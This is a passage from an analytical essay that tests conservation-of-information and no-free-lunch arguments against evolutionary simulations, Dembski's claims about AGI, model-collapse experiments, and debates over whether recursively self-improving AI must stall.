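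### The shortest road network

A fair complaint about both ev and Dawkins's weasel program is that their fitness tests contain the correct answer. Dave Thomas wrote a program to see what happens when the fitness test doesn't contain the answer, and described it in *Target?* (The Panda's Thumb, 2006). He used Steiner's problem, which asks for the shortest network of straight roads that connects a given set of towns. Roads may meet at junctions outside the towns, and the hard part is deciding how many junctions to have and where to put them.

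Thomas's version has five towns. Each genome is a string of 62 characters that gives the number of extra junctions (up to four), their coordinates, and a yes or no for each possible road. The program starts with around 2,000 random strings out of about 3 × 10^35 possible ones, gives shorter networks a better chance of breeding, and adds mutations and exchanges of genetic material. The fitness test adds up the lengths of the roads and gives a very bad score to any network that leaves a town unconnected, but it doesn't contain a description of a good network.

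After 100 to 200 generations, or a few hundred thousand networks, each run settled on one of about a dozen designs. The ideal network, with a length of 1,212 units, appeared in about 1 run in 200. Another design, only 5 units longer and with one fewer junction, appeared in 9% of runs. Thomas had known the ideal network beforehand, but he hadn't specified it or any of the others. He called the other designs MacGyvers, after the television hero who improvises with whatever is at hand.

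The Panda's Thumb post also claims that the networks are irreducibly complex in Behe's sense, since removing a road can cut a town off. The random networks at the start have many more roads than they need, and selection for shorter networks removes the spare ones until every remaining road is essential. Losing spare parts is therefore one way to evolve a system that, like Behe's mousetrap, needs all its parts, although it doesn't follow that any particular biological system evolved like this.

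When Thomas discussed the program with Dembski in 2001, Dembski told him that he was front-loading the ideal solution. Ewert, Dembski and Marks later argued in "Climbing the Steiner Tree" (abstract in the blog post *Subindo a Árvore de Steiner*, 2012) that programs like this succeed by using the programmer's prior knowledge, not through anything intrinsic to the algorithm. Thomas objects in The Panda's Thumb (2016) that a discussion by Ewert replaced Steiner's problem with the minimum spanning tree, a much simpler problem in which roads can meet only at the towns.

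Thomas did tell the program where the towns were, how to measure a road, and that shorter was better. Together these facts determine which network is the shortest, much as axioms determine theorems, so the answer was already there, but only in the sense that it is there for anyone who has read the problem and not yet solved it. Thomas (2010), in *War of the Weasels*, recounts a public contest in which the algorithm did better than a representative of the intelligent design community. One contest is weak evidence, but it illustrates that someone can know how to judge a network without knowing a good one.

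### Avida and a mathematician's caution

Avida is a more elaborate system, in which the organisms are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. In experiments that Lenski and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2003, programs earned extra processing time for performing certain logical operations. Some programs descended from ancestors with low or intermediate fitness evolved to perform complicated operations built from simpler ones. Some of the solutions surprised the researchers. They concluded that their findings show how complex functions can originate by random mutation and natural selection.

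The vivisection of ev makes much the same charge against Avida as against ev, that a simple hill-climbing search makes better use of the information in the program. Meester (2009) raises a more interesting objection in *Simulation of biological evolution and the NFL theorems*. He is a mathematician who accepts evolution and has criticised Dembski elsewhere. He agrees with Häggström that the no free lunch theorem doesn't apply to living things, but he thinks it does have a lesson for simulations.

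Meester's example is a program that finds the word YES. A correct first letter scores 1, a correct second letter 2 and a correct third letter 4, so the total reveals exactly which letters are right. The program keeps those and guesses the rest. If a researcher's program finds YES every time, one can be sure that the researcher chose the algorithm and the scores to work together. Meester argues that the same is true of Avida. A program can reach a very special target only if the programmer used insight into the goal to tailor the algorithm to the fitness function, which makes the simulation "intrinsically teleological". Darwinian evolution is by definition not teleological, so he concludes that the simulation can't explain how complexity arises in nature. He doesn't think surprising solutions weaken this argument, because the route to YES is unpredictable too. He doesn't object to simulations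 of processes like antibiotic resistance, where nobody is trying to reach a special target.

Part of this seems right. No simulation can settle whether real fitness landscapes have the kind of stepping stones that Avida's programmers provided, because that is a question about organisms. But Meester's claim about tailoring goes beyond the theorem, as he admits, and the evidence from other programs is against it. The same ev code evolves recognisers for whatever positions it picks at the start of a run, so nobody needs to tailor it to a particular set. Hill-climbing also works on many smooth landscapes, including ones that its user knows very little about.

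The simulation's purpose also matters. Showing that eyes evolved requires evidence about eyes. But Dembski had earlier claimed that no combination of chance and necessity could generate specified complexity, and a single artificial example can refute a claim that something is impossible in principle.

### Bits per generation

Biologists were calculating how fast selection accumulates information decades before this dispute. Kimura, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability of getting a genome by chance, which is much like Dembski's measure. He found that the rate of gain is proportional to the substitutional load L, the fitness a population loses while a better allele replaces a worse one:

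rate = L / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 L bits per generation

He estimated L at 0.199, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He calculated a total of around 10^8 bits for the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, when most major animal groups appeared.

David MacKay later found that a population can gain information much faster with sex. With mutation alone, the population in his model gains at most about 1 bit per generation. (ev, which has no recombination, gained 64 bits in 704 generations, or about 1 bit every 11 generations.) With recombination, the population can gain on the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome.

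A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose 10,000 genes each have a good or a bad allele at random. A typical organism then has 5,000 good alleles, give or take 50, and the better half of a large population averages about 5,040. If only that half breeds, and recombination reshuffles the alleles so that the offspring vary as much as their parents did, the next round of selection can add about 40 more. At this pace, nearly all the alleles are good within a few hundred generations. That is 10,000 bits in total, or tens of bits per generation on average. Without recombination, descendants of the few best genomes soon take over, and further progress depends on new mutations.

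MacKay's calculation assumes that each allele adds the same amount to fitness whatever other alleles are present. Robert Worden, who in 1995 derived a limit of a small fraction of a bit per generation, considers this assumption so unrealistic that he thinks MacKay's result is irrelevant to any actual organism.

Hledík and colleagues have since proved a more general bound, which doesn't require alleles to act independently. The gain per generation is at most

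k × N × C

where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies within the population, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. This is N times higher than the early limits, but populations get close to it only when selection on each gene is weak.

Strong selection gains less information per unit of C than weak selection can. Suppose a beneficial allele appears in one member of a population of 100. Without selection, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of taking over. Selection can make that certain by letting only the carrier breed, which gains log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits but uses 6.6 units of C, or 1 unit per bit. Weak selection that only slightly raises the odds gains much less in total, but it can gain up to 100 bits per unit of C.

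Small amounts of information in each gene can add up across a genome. In one of the team's simulations, 40 organisms with 1,000 genes each maintained 88 bits of information, although selection was so weak that each gene held less than a tenth of a bit. In principle, the bound would allow a population of 10,000 to accumulate 6 × 10^8 bits, equivalent to a tenth of the human genome, in about a million generations. The team thinks this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains.

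These results limit how fast selection can add information to a genome, and the limits depend on population size, variation and the number of generations. A design advocate could reasonably ask whether a given adaptation had enough time. But none of the results implies that the total amount of information has to stay the same.

### Is a transfer a gain?

The two sides disagree less about the mechanism than the tone of their exchanges suggests. In 2011, Marks wrote that he and his co-authors agree with Schneider that the genome gains information by extracting it from the environment. Schneider thought this ended the argument, but Marks and his co-authors did not, because they had always said that evolutionary programs use information that already exists.

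Whether the result counts as new information depends on whether one counts the mice alone or the mice and the valley together. The mice have genes that reflect the colour of the ground, and their ancestors' genes didn't, so the information is new to the mice. It isn't new to the mice and the valley together, because the colour was already there and the mice have only copied it. Biologists need only the first claim, because they are trying to explain how organisms come to suit their surroundings. The comparison with money is misleading because a payment leaves the payer with less, while the ground keeps its colour as the mice come to match it. The mutual information rises from zero to nearly 1 bit without any matching loss elsewhere.

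The other disagreement is about where the information ultimately comes from. In a passage of *No Free Lunch* that Schneider quotes, Dembski argues that if counting mistakes matches what happens in nature, then nature must be "chock-full of design", and selection is merely a means of expressing it. But this doesn't follow from the transfer of information into the genome. In ev, the roughly 67 bits about where the sites are came from the program's arbitrary choice of positions, which no person had to know. Schneider did decide that binding there would matter to survival, and a design advocate can say that nature needs someone to make the equivalent decision. Schneider answers that a cliff selects against animals that can't see it, and that geology is enough to explain the cliff.

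## How do design advocates apply the law to artificial intelligence?

Design advocates who write about AI argue that the information in an AI system comes from people, and that a system cut off from people can only use up what they gave it. These advocates seldom consider natural sources of information like Schneider's cliff.

Some of design advocates' arguments about AI are closer to the law of conservation of information than others. In the Mind Matters interview transcript *Bill Dembski* (2025), Dembski states the law and later says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match and then exceed people at every mental task, is unachievable. He doesn't derive that claim from the law, but argues that people do much more with much less, since Tesla's self-driving software processes over a trillion video frames a week and people learn to drive from far fewer. His point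 about efficiency is reasonable, but it doesn't limit what a machine can do with plenty of data.

### The oracle problem

In computer science, an oracle is an outside source of information that a program can consult. Alan Turing proposed the idea in 1938. Dembski's example is a trading program with an oracle that knows tomorrow's share prices. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In his 2024 essay *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, Dembski argues that these models also depend on oracles, and that "we are the oracles".

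He sets aside the people who create these models, the human writing the models learn from, and the people who train them further. He claims that even after all this work, the models need people to keep feeding them new information. An AGI would have to learn and grow without us, so he calls this problem "the death knell for AGI".

Dembski gives a mathematical reason for this. A neural network, the kind of program behind language models, represents everything as points in a space with a fixed, finite number of dimensions. Each point is a combination of finitely many basis vectors, the space's basic directions. Dembski says that these combinations are also convex, meaning weighted averages, and that they therefore converge on "a point of mediocrity". He concludes that a network can't output anything fundamentally new, and that one that learns from its own output engages in "self-cannibalism"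 and eventually fails. He says that creativity always adds a dimension, which only an oracle can supply.

### Finite dimensions and averages

The number of dimensions in a space is how many numbers it takes to locate a point, and it doesn't determine how many points there are. Two numbers, the distances east and north of the corner, locate any place on a map, but the map can show many places. Similarly, people can keep writing new books in English with the same 26 letters.

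A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Unless its makers cut off the unlikely ones, the model gives each of these texts a nonzero probability, so it could in principle produce any text that a person could write in those tokens. Producing a good one is the hard part. This is a search problem, and the number of dimensions doesn't determine how well a search will do.

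Dembski's own definition of information doesn't require a new dimension either. In the interview, he gives the example of telling someone that he is in Texas, which conveys information by narrowing the possibilities, although Texas was already on the map. His essay's main example of an oracle is the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who described how ideas collided one sleepless night until pairs of them "interlocked". Poincaré later realised, while stepping onto a bus, that some transformations he had been using were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. Both discoveries connected things he already knew about, which is evidence that combining old ideas can produce something new, although Dembski would say that the connections came to Poincaré from outside.

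The claim about averages is mistaken in a different way. In a convex combination, the weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the result always lies among the things combined. Mixing paints works like this, and mixing the mixtures again tends towards brown. Neural networks don't combine their training data this way, and neither does a straight line fitted to data. A line fitted to the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) predicts 20 for an input of 10, which can't be an average of 2 and 4. Networks are more flexible than straight lines because they apply nonlinear functions between their layers.

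Parts of a language model do compute convex combinations. One part averages information from different positions in the text, and the final output is a list of probabilities that sum to 1. But the model picks a token according to those probabilities. A chess program that gives one move a probability of 60% and another 40% plays one or the other, because moves can't be averaged.

Dembski's remarks on AlphaZero are hard to reconcile with any of this. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing millions of games against itself. Dembski accepts that it improved "without ongoing human intervention", and he attributes this to games having clear measures of good and bad play. But AlphaZero's neural network also has finitely many dimensions, so if that were enough to make a system depend on human oracles, AlphaZero would have needed them too.

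### Programs that write programs

Marks, Dembski's co-author on the search theorems, addressed self-improvement more directly in a 2019 interview. Asked in Mind Matters' *Sorry, AI can’t do our thinking for us* whether AI could outsmart people, he says he doesn't believe that programs will write better programs that in turn write even better ones. Writing a better program takes creativity, he says, and a program has creativity only if the programmer put it there. He adds that researchers who tried to evolve smarter programs have largely given up.

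Those failures were evidence of a sort, but they came from one family of methods, and Marks mentions people who were excited about trying others. His argument about creativity doesn't depend on any evidence. He begins by saying that his calculator adds faster than he does, so he accepts that a program can outperform a person at some tasks. Crediting the programmer for the calculator's speed doesn't reduce that speed. Similarly, if a program wrote a better program, and this continued for a hundred rounds, Marks could credit the first programmer with all the creativity, but that wouldn't make the hundredth program any less capable.

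### The law applied to training

The most explicit application of the law to AI training is *Model Collapse without Human Intelligence*, which appeared in August 2026 on a website of York University in Toronto. The page has no byline, but the author is very probably Jonathan S. Ostroff, because the site's address begins with "jso" and a post from a few days earlier has the name "jonathan" at the top. His York University staff profile, *Jonathan S. Ostroff*, lists him as a professor emeritus of electrical engineering and computer science. His field is formal methods, which use mathematics to show that software behaves correctly.

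In this version of the law, functional information stays the same or declines unless a conscious intelligence sustains it. The page supports this with the treasure map example from Dembski's 2025 monograph, in which directions to the right map are no easier to find than the map itself, and the same is true at every further level. It concludes that a system's functional information can't exceed the initial human input "unless a conscious agent intervenes", however many "training iterations" the system goes through.

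Dembski's theorem doesn't imply this. The levels of search in his example go backwards, from the treasure to the map and then to the directions for finding the map, while training goes forwards. A good map may be hard to find, but someone who has one can still walk to the treasure. The p/q bound is also about random draws, and a round of training isn't one, because it starts from the previous round's result and changes it in response to measured errors. The theorem contains only probabilities of success, with no term for human input, and its proof doesn't depend on whether conscious beings exist.

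Elsewhere the page says, more cautiously, that AI may need human supervision only to set and maintain standards, not for every immediate improvement. It also lists "other external sources" among the possible sources of an AI system's knowledge. This position is much easier to defend, but an external source doesn't have to be conscious.

### Who built the checker?

A proof checker is one such source. Lean, a widely used one, checks whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier steps under fixed rules. Suppose a model writes a thousand attempted proofs and Lean accepts one. Another program can then train the model on the accepted proof and discard the rest. This process can repeat for hours without human supervision, and Lean isn't conscious.

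According to the York page, any intelligence in Lean is "inherited from the people who designed the rules". This is the best answer left to Dembski. It is historically true, but it abandons the oracle problem as he stated it. Dembski set aside the human role in creating AI systems and claimed that the systems need people continually. Answering that people once built the checker returns to the displacement argument, which concerns where the help came from and leaves open how much it can achieve.

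The answer also makes the limit on AI extremely high. The people who wrote Lean's rules didn't know every proof the rules would allow, just as Thomas could write a test for road networks without describing the networks his program would find. If "human input" includes everything that follows from rules people wrote, it includes every proof Lean would ever accept, including those no one has found. An AI system could prove new theorems indefinitely without exceeding human input in this sense.

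The answer is stronger where nobody has written down a test. Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether the theorem was worth proving, and people may have to keep making judgements like that.

### Why people would be exempt

Dembski sees that his argument might also apply to people. If creativity needs an oracle, human creativity must need one too, and he thinks a purely mechanistic world would have none. He answers that the world isn't mechanistic. He compares people to a radio, which plays a symphony it didn't compose, and says they are conduits for information from elsewhere. He argues that physics allows this because quantum indeterminacy "cannot rule out" information from transcendent sources.

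Failing to rule something out isn't evidence for it, and Dembski would presumably object if a biologist argued this way about an evolutionary path. The argument also doesn't distinguish people from machines. Computer chips are subject to quantum physics too, and some devices use quantum events to generate random numbers. If information from beyond the physical world can enter a brain through such events, Dembski needs to explain why it couldn't enter a computer.

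People also get new information in a more ordinary way, by looking at the world. An engineer who loads a bridge until it cracks learns something that wasn't in her head before, even if her brain is entirely mechanical. The bridge fits Dembski's definition of an oracle as a source outside the program. He objects that language models are "entirely enclosed in a world of words", which was a fair description of a model trained only on text but isn't true of all AI. The cameras on Tesla's cars record roads and weather, and the weather doesn't come from a human mind, even though people drive the cars.

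### Copies of copies

Dembski also appeals to experiments on model collapse, in which a generative model loses variety and accuracy through repeated training on model output. He quotes the abstract of "The Curse of Recursion", an early version of the paper that Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) published in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs* describes their main experiment. The team started with OPT-125m, a small language model already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue passages of text, trained the next version on the results, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model was writing nonsense, and it responded to a prompt about 14th-century architecture with a list of types of jackrabbit. When the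 team kept some of the original data in the mix, the damage was minor. Shumailov told the magazine that collapse was unlikely to affect ordinary users, because the big companies check their data for such drift.

Rare things disappear first, and a short calculation explains why. Suppose a word makes up one in 30,000 of the words in a text, and the next model learns from a random sample of 30,000 words. The sample misses that word with probability

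(1 − 1/30,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.37

Once a word disappears from its training data, a model that only reproduces the word frequencies it has seen can never use that word again. Population geneticists call the same process genetic drift. In a small population without selection, rare alleles disappear by chance, and only mutation or migration can bring them back.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested how far this comparison goes. One set of models predicted each word from the two before it. The first model learned from 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later one learned from the same amount of text, produced in one of several ways. The results after twelve generations are given below as perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts human text it hasn't seen.

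| Source of each generation's text | Rare words remaining | Growth in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model only | 20% | 7.7 times |
| Previous model plus 10% fresh human text | 49% | 2.8 times |
| Previous model plus 30% fresh human text | 75% | 1.6 times |
| Previous model plus 50% fresh human text | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All earlier text kept | 100% | 1.3 times |

Le predicted the share of rare words to within 0.03 at every generation using the standard equations for genetic drift, with fresh text in place of migrants and no parameters fitted to the results. So in these simple models, collapse is what happens to a population without selection. In Schneider's simulation, the information in the binding sites also fell to zero when he turned selection off. Selection had put that information there, so its loss was not evidence against selection.

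Le also repeated the experiment with OPT-125m, starting each generation from the original pretrained model. After ten generations on its own output, 59% of the rare words remained, compared with the 33% predicted from drift. Le suggests that the pretrained model probably kept resupplying them.

Another of Le's experiments gives Dembski some support. The models had to learn 2,000 fictional facts, some of which changed between generations. The faster the facts changed, the more outdated answers the models gave. Even a perfect copy goes out of date, so a model continually needs new reports from outside to keep up with a changing world. Le also warns that people will stop producing those reports if they ask models instead of finding things out themselves. People usually write the reports, but they can also come from instruments such as thermometers.

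### Keeping the old data

In the basic collapse experiments, each generation's output replaces the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the new output to all the earlier data. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. When new stories replaced the old, the models' errors on unseen stories rose with each generation. When the stories accumulated, errors stayed level or fell. Replacing the data with an equally large amount of model output still made the models worse, though more slowly, so the benefit didn't come only from having more text.

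Their proof for linear models, which are much simpler, shows how accumulation can do this. With replacement, every generation adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, new output is a shrinking part of the data, and generation i adds only about 1/i² as much. The total is then proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never reaches 1.65, however many generations there are.

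The result doesn't always hold. Accumulation only slowed the decline of a model that generated pictures of faces, and the faces still lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data. Preserving information by keeping the old data also doesn't explain how a system could gain any.

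The original data in these experiments didn't have to come from humans. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection. The later models avoided collapse because they kept learning from these stories, which their own mistakes couldn't change.

### A filter without a person

The York page's main example of model collapse is *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which reports results both with and without selection. (The page gives Guo's name as "Gao".) Guo and colleagues trained two language models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, each with about seven billion parameters, for ten generations. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the next generation learned from all of them, a random 70%, or the best 70%. A larger language model chose the best passages by scoring whether a reader could answer questions from each one, whether it was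 consistent, and whether its meaning survived summarising.

One of their measures was compositionality, meaning how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. For example, a sentence about a girl giving her brother an apple has the same structure as one about a bank giving a customer a loan if both put the giver, the gift and the recipient in the same order. For LLaMA-2, compositionality started at 0.41. Without a filter, it rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. With the random filter, it ended at 0.33, almost the same as with no filter. With the scoring filter, it ended at 0.48, above both its starting value and the 0.43 measured in human writing.

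The York page cites the decline but not the result with the scoring filter, which is evidence against its conclusion. With the filter, compositionality didn't collapse, even though no conscious agent corrected the text. A defender could reply that the larger model passed on some of what it had learned from human writing. That is quite possible, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can improve indefinitely on its own. Even with the filter, irregular verb forms such as "wrung" declined by 15%, compared with 43% without it.

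Selection also has to favour the right output. In Le's experiments with Darwin's text, one filter kept the model output that looked most likely when judged against separate human writing. Only 2% of the rare words survived, compared with 20% when the filter kept a random half of the output. Rare words make a sentence look less likely, so the filter removed the same words that the models were losing.

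The York page compares model collapse to "error catastrophe", an idea from research on the origin of life. If copying errors arise faster than selection can remove them, a population loses the information in its genes. The comparison is good, but it doesn't support the claim that a conscious agent is needed. Below that error rate, selection preserves the information without anyone inspecting the copies, because badly damaged ones leave fewer descendants.

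## Do no free lunch results show that self-improving AI must stall?

Some AI researchers share design advocates' doubts about self-improving AI, and have argued against it with the no free lunch theorem, which Dembski had used against evolution. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea they argue against to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

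### Chollet's essay

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, argued against this idea in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He objects to treating intelligence as a brain in a jar that can keep getting smarter whatever its situation. Under the no free lunch theorem, no algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. Chollet concludes that general intelligence does not exist, and that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, such as being an octopus or being human. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would even learn to use its eight limbs, because human brains have built-in expectations about hands, mouths and eyes.

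Chollet infers that nobody can raise intelligence without limit just by tuning a brain, any more than a factory can raise its output just by speeding up the conveyor belt. He says most human problem-solving ability is in books, computers and institutions. He thinks civilisation as a whole may eventually build superhuman AI, but that AI won't be able to build something greater than itself, "no more than any of us can". He also points out that self-improving systems are already common, since robots help to make better robots and money makes more money. He says such systems run into bottlenecks and make linear progress or level off. For example, he says physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950.

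The Discovery Institute, an intelligent design organisation, publishes Mind Matters, which quoted the no free lunch passage approvingly in 2018. It also quoted Chollet's argument that if one person could design an intelligence in a lifetime, one of the billions who have lived would have done it by now. In 1900, someone could have used the same reasoning to argue that no one could design an aeroplane. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Chollet's own view that what people can do depends on the tools around them.

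### A thousand heads in a row

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about self-improving AI since the 1990s, answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. His main reply to the theorem is that the real world isn't a random draw from all possible problems.

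Suppose a coin has landed heads 1,000 times in a row. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, the next toss is still 50-50, because 1,000 heads followed by a tail is exactly as probable as 1,001 heads. Laplace's rule of succession starts from a different assumption, that the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next head a probability of

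(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

which after 1,000 heads is 1,001/1,002. Yudkowsky uses rules like this to explain what "more general" can mean. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance suits one particular coin. Laplace's rule can learn the bias of any coin. A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would settle on a one in three chance of heads and never notice the order. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no computer could carry out, favours whatever short programs can generate and would learn any such pattern. None of these methods works on every conceivable sequence, but each works in more of the situations that the real world is likely to present.

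Laplace's rule must do worse than the 50-50 prediction on some sequences, but not by much. One way to score a prediction method is to take −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so that fewer bits are better. The 50-50 method scores 1,000 bits on any sequence of 1,000 flips. Laplace's rule scores about 10 bits on 1,000 heads in a row, and about 1,005 on a patternless sequence with exactly 500 heads.

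If equal weighting described the world accurately, human science would also be as impossible as superhuman AI, because nobody could learn anything from experience. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a short counting proof of what Schaffer had found for learning, that past answers are no guide to the next one if every possible pattern counts equally. The explainer *What are the no free lunch theorems* notes that an AGI has to work in only one universe, ours. Häggström had made essentially the same objection to Dembski's use of the theorem.

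Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem leaves plenty of room for self-improvement. In the example with three points in a row, a program that rewrites itself to start at the right end instead of the left finds a 1 on its first try in three of the four non-decreasing functions instead of one. The theorem requires an equal loss on the other four functions, but if the program is never run on those, it has still improved. Grigoryan (2026), in *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, warns students against reading "no algorithm is universally best" as "no better algorithm exists for my problem".

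A stronger theorem might be more worrying. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the existing theorems uninteresting, since nobody needs an AI that works in every environment, but raises the possibility that it might be very hard to build one that works in most. That could be true, but showing it would require evidence about the environments that matter, which the no free lunch theorem doesn't provide.

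### Specialists and generalists

Some writers use the phrase "no free lunch" for a different argument, about trade-offs. In the essay *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, first published in July 2017, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel says he doesn't want to rely on the theorem itself, because it covers all possibilities without weighting them by how likely they are to exist. He proposes a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that adapting a brain or a network to one task handicaps it at others. He thinks no organism could be hardier than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas, and that a superintelligence is impossible for the same reason.

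This avoids the error about averages, but trade-offs only limit a system that already performs as well as its resources allow. A commenter on the essay points out that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Another reply, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, argues that the constraints on evolved brains needn't apply to artificial ones. In a later note, Hoel accepts that single systems now do well at many tasks. He expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime but still rules out true superintelligence.

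Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, cite the theorem itself against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. They then restate it as the claim that a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This is a reasonable argument but a separate one, since the theorem doesn't involve energy. They also say that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry won't match a specialist at either, which doesn't follow from a theorem about the average over all problems. As they acknowledge, learning two tasks together can help or hurt, depending on how much the tasks have in common.

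Their paper is useful here because they don't expect AI to stall. They think systems can surpass people through self-play, evolutionary search and exploration in simulation. They want researchers to aim for AI that can learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and to measure it by how quickly it picks up new skills. They use the theorem to argue against the word "general", which they are happy to do without.

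Yann LeCun, one of the team, had already argued publicly about that word with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Even if both sides are right, it is still an open question how much better a machine could get at the problems people care about.

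### General for which tasks?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) formalizes the complaint about generality by defining AGI relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. The same system can then count as general under one distribution but not under another. Majumdar proves this by putting all the probability first on a task the system does well and then on one it does badly.

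This is correct, and it applies to people as well as AI. A doctor who is excellent with one hospital's patients would do badly if every patient spoke a language she didn't know. The result is a good reason to specify the tasks when calling a system general, but it doesn't limit how well a system can do on those tasks.

Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system stop being general, but the proof shows something weaker. For example, if the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and the system fails on none in the current mix, it stops qualifying only when tasks it can't do make up more than 5% of the new mix.

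The paper's conclusion about self-improvement comes from Rice's theorem, not from no free lunch results. The theorem implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given nontrivial property of behaviour, such as general intelligence. Majumdar concludes that a self-improvement scheme is ill-posed if it depends on the system certifying its own generality or its successor's. But engineers can show that one bridge is stronger than another without a method for judging all possible bridges. Majumdar accepts that a system may still improve on the tasks it observes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) also finds that no universal test of improvement exists, but shows that guarantees become possible again if each evaluation has a limit and the number of proposals is finite.

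### Designing a successor

An AI that designs its successor performs what Dembski and Marks call a search for a search. Yampolskiy applies the no free lunch theorem to this case in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. He writes that universal search over possible minds won't be feasible because "we have no information to reduce the size of the search space".

Searching all possible programs is certainly hopeless, but an AI system trying to build a better successor has information to start from. It can use its own code, which works, and records of which earlier changes helped. Yampolskiy measures the difficulty of the search by counting every conceivable program, much as Dembski counts every conceivable fitness landscape. His claim is one remark in a long list of possible obstacles, most of which don't involve the theorem. The no free lunch argument also doesn't apply to a second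 approach described in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), in which a system with some scientific competence engineers its replacement and tests it.

The p/q bound does limit an AI that picks successors blindly. Suppose the programs in an enormous collection pass a test of research skill with an average probability of one in a million. At most two in a million of them can pass at least half the time, so an AI that adopted one at random without testing it would almost certainly replace itself with something useless. Now suppose the AI considers only small changes to its own code, and the resulting programs pass 40% of the time on average. The same bound allows up to 80% of them to pass at least half the time. The theorem gives no reason to use the enormous collection instead of this one.

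Testing makes an even bigger difference. Suppose 1 proposed successor in 1,000 is an improvement and the AI has a reliable test. It makes 5,000 proposals, each independent of the others. The probability that at least one is an improvement is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993

or about 99.3%. Without the test, this would be little use, because a proposal picked at random would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an improvement. Going from that chance to near certainty takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and the tests supply them. A single verdict carries only about 0.011 bits, because it is nearly always "no better", but 5,000 verdicts carry about 57 bits between them. Nobody has to know beforehand which proposal will pass.

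If only 1 proposal in 2^100 is an improvement, a system that tests a billion proposals per second would take about 40 trillion years on average to find one. Whether testing is practical therefore depends on how common improvements are among the proposals the system actually makes, which are mostly variations on its present design.

The share of small changes that are improvements can be very different from the share of all designs that are good. On the smooth landscape for 1,000 DNA bases, only one sequence in 10^602 is the fittest. Yet when 49 bases are still wrong, at least 49 of the 3,000 possible single changes are improvements, or about 1 in 61. On a random landscape of the same size, a climber soon reaches a point where none of the 3,000 changes is an improvement. An average over all landscapes includes both cases, so it can't be used to tell which one a given climber is in. The same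 is true of an average over all possible AI designs. For AI, the share of good proposals also depends on who makes them, since a skilled engineer's suggestions are better than random edits to the code.

### Bad tests and harder problems

The calculation assumed a perfect test. Suppose instead that the test passes every real improvement but also passes 1% of the other proposals. On average, 5 real improvements and about 50 false ones will pass out of the 5,000 proposals, so a proposal that passes has only a 9% chance of being a real improvement. Testing those proposals again raises the chance to about 91% for the ones that pass twice, as long as the errors are independent. If the test passes the same bad proposals every time, repeating it doesn't help, and the system may make itself worse while its test results indicate improvement. Flawed tests are a much better reason to expect trouble than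 the no free lunch theorem.

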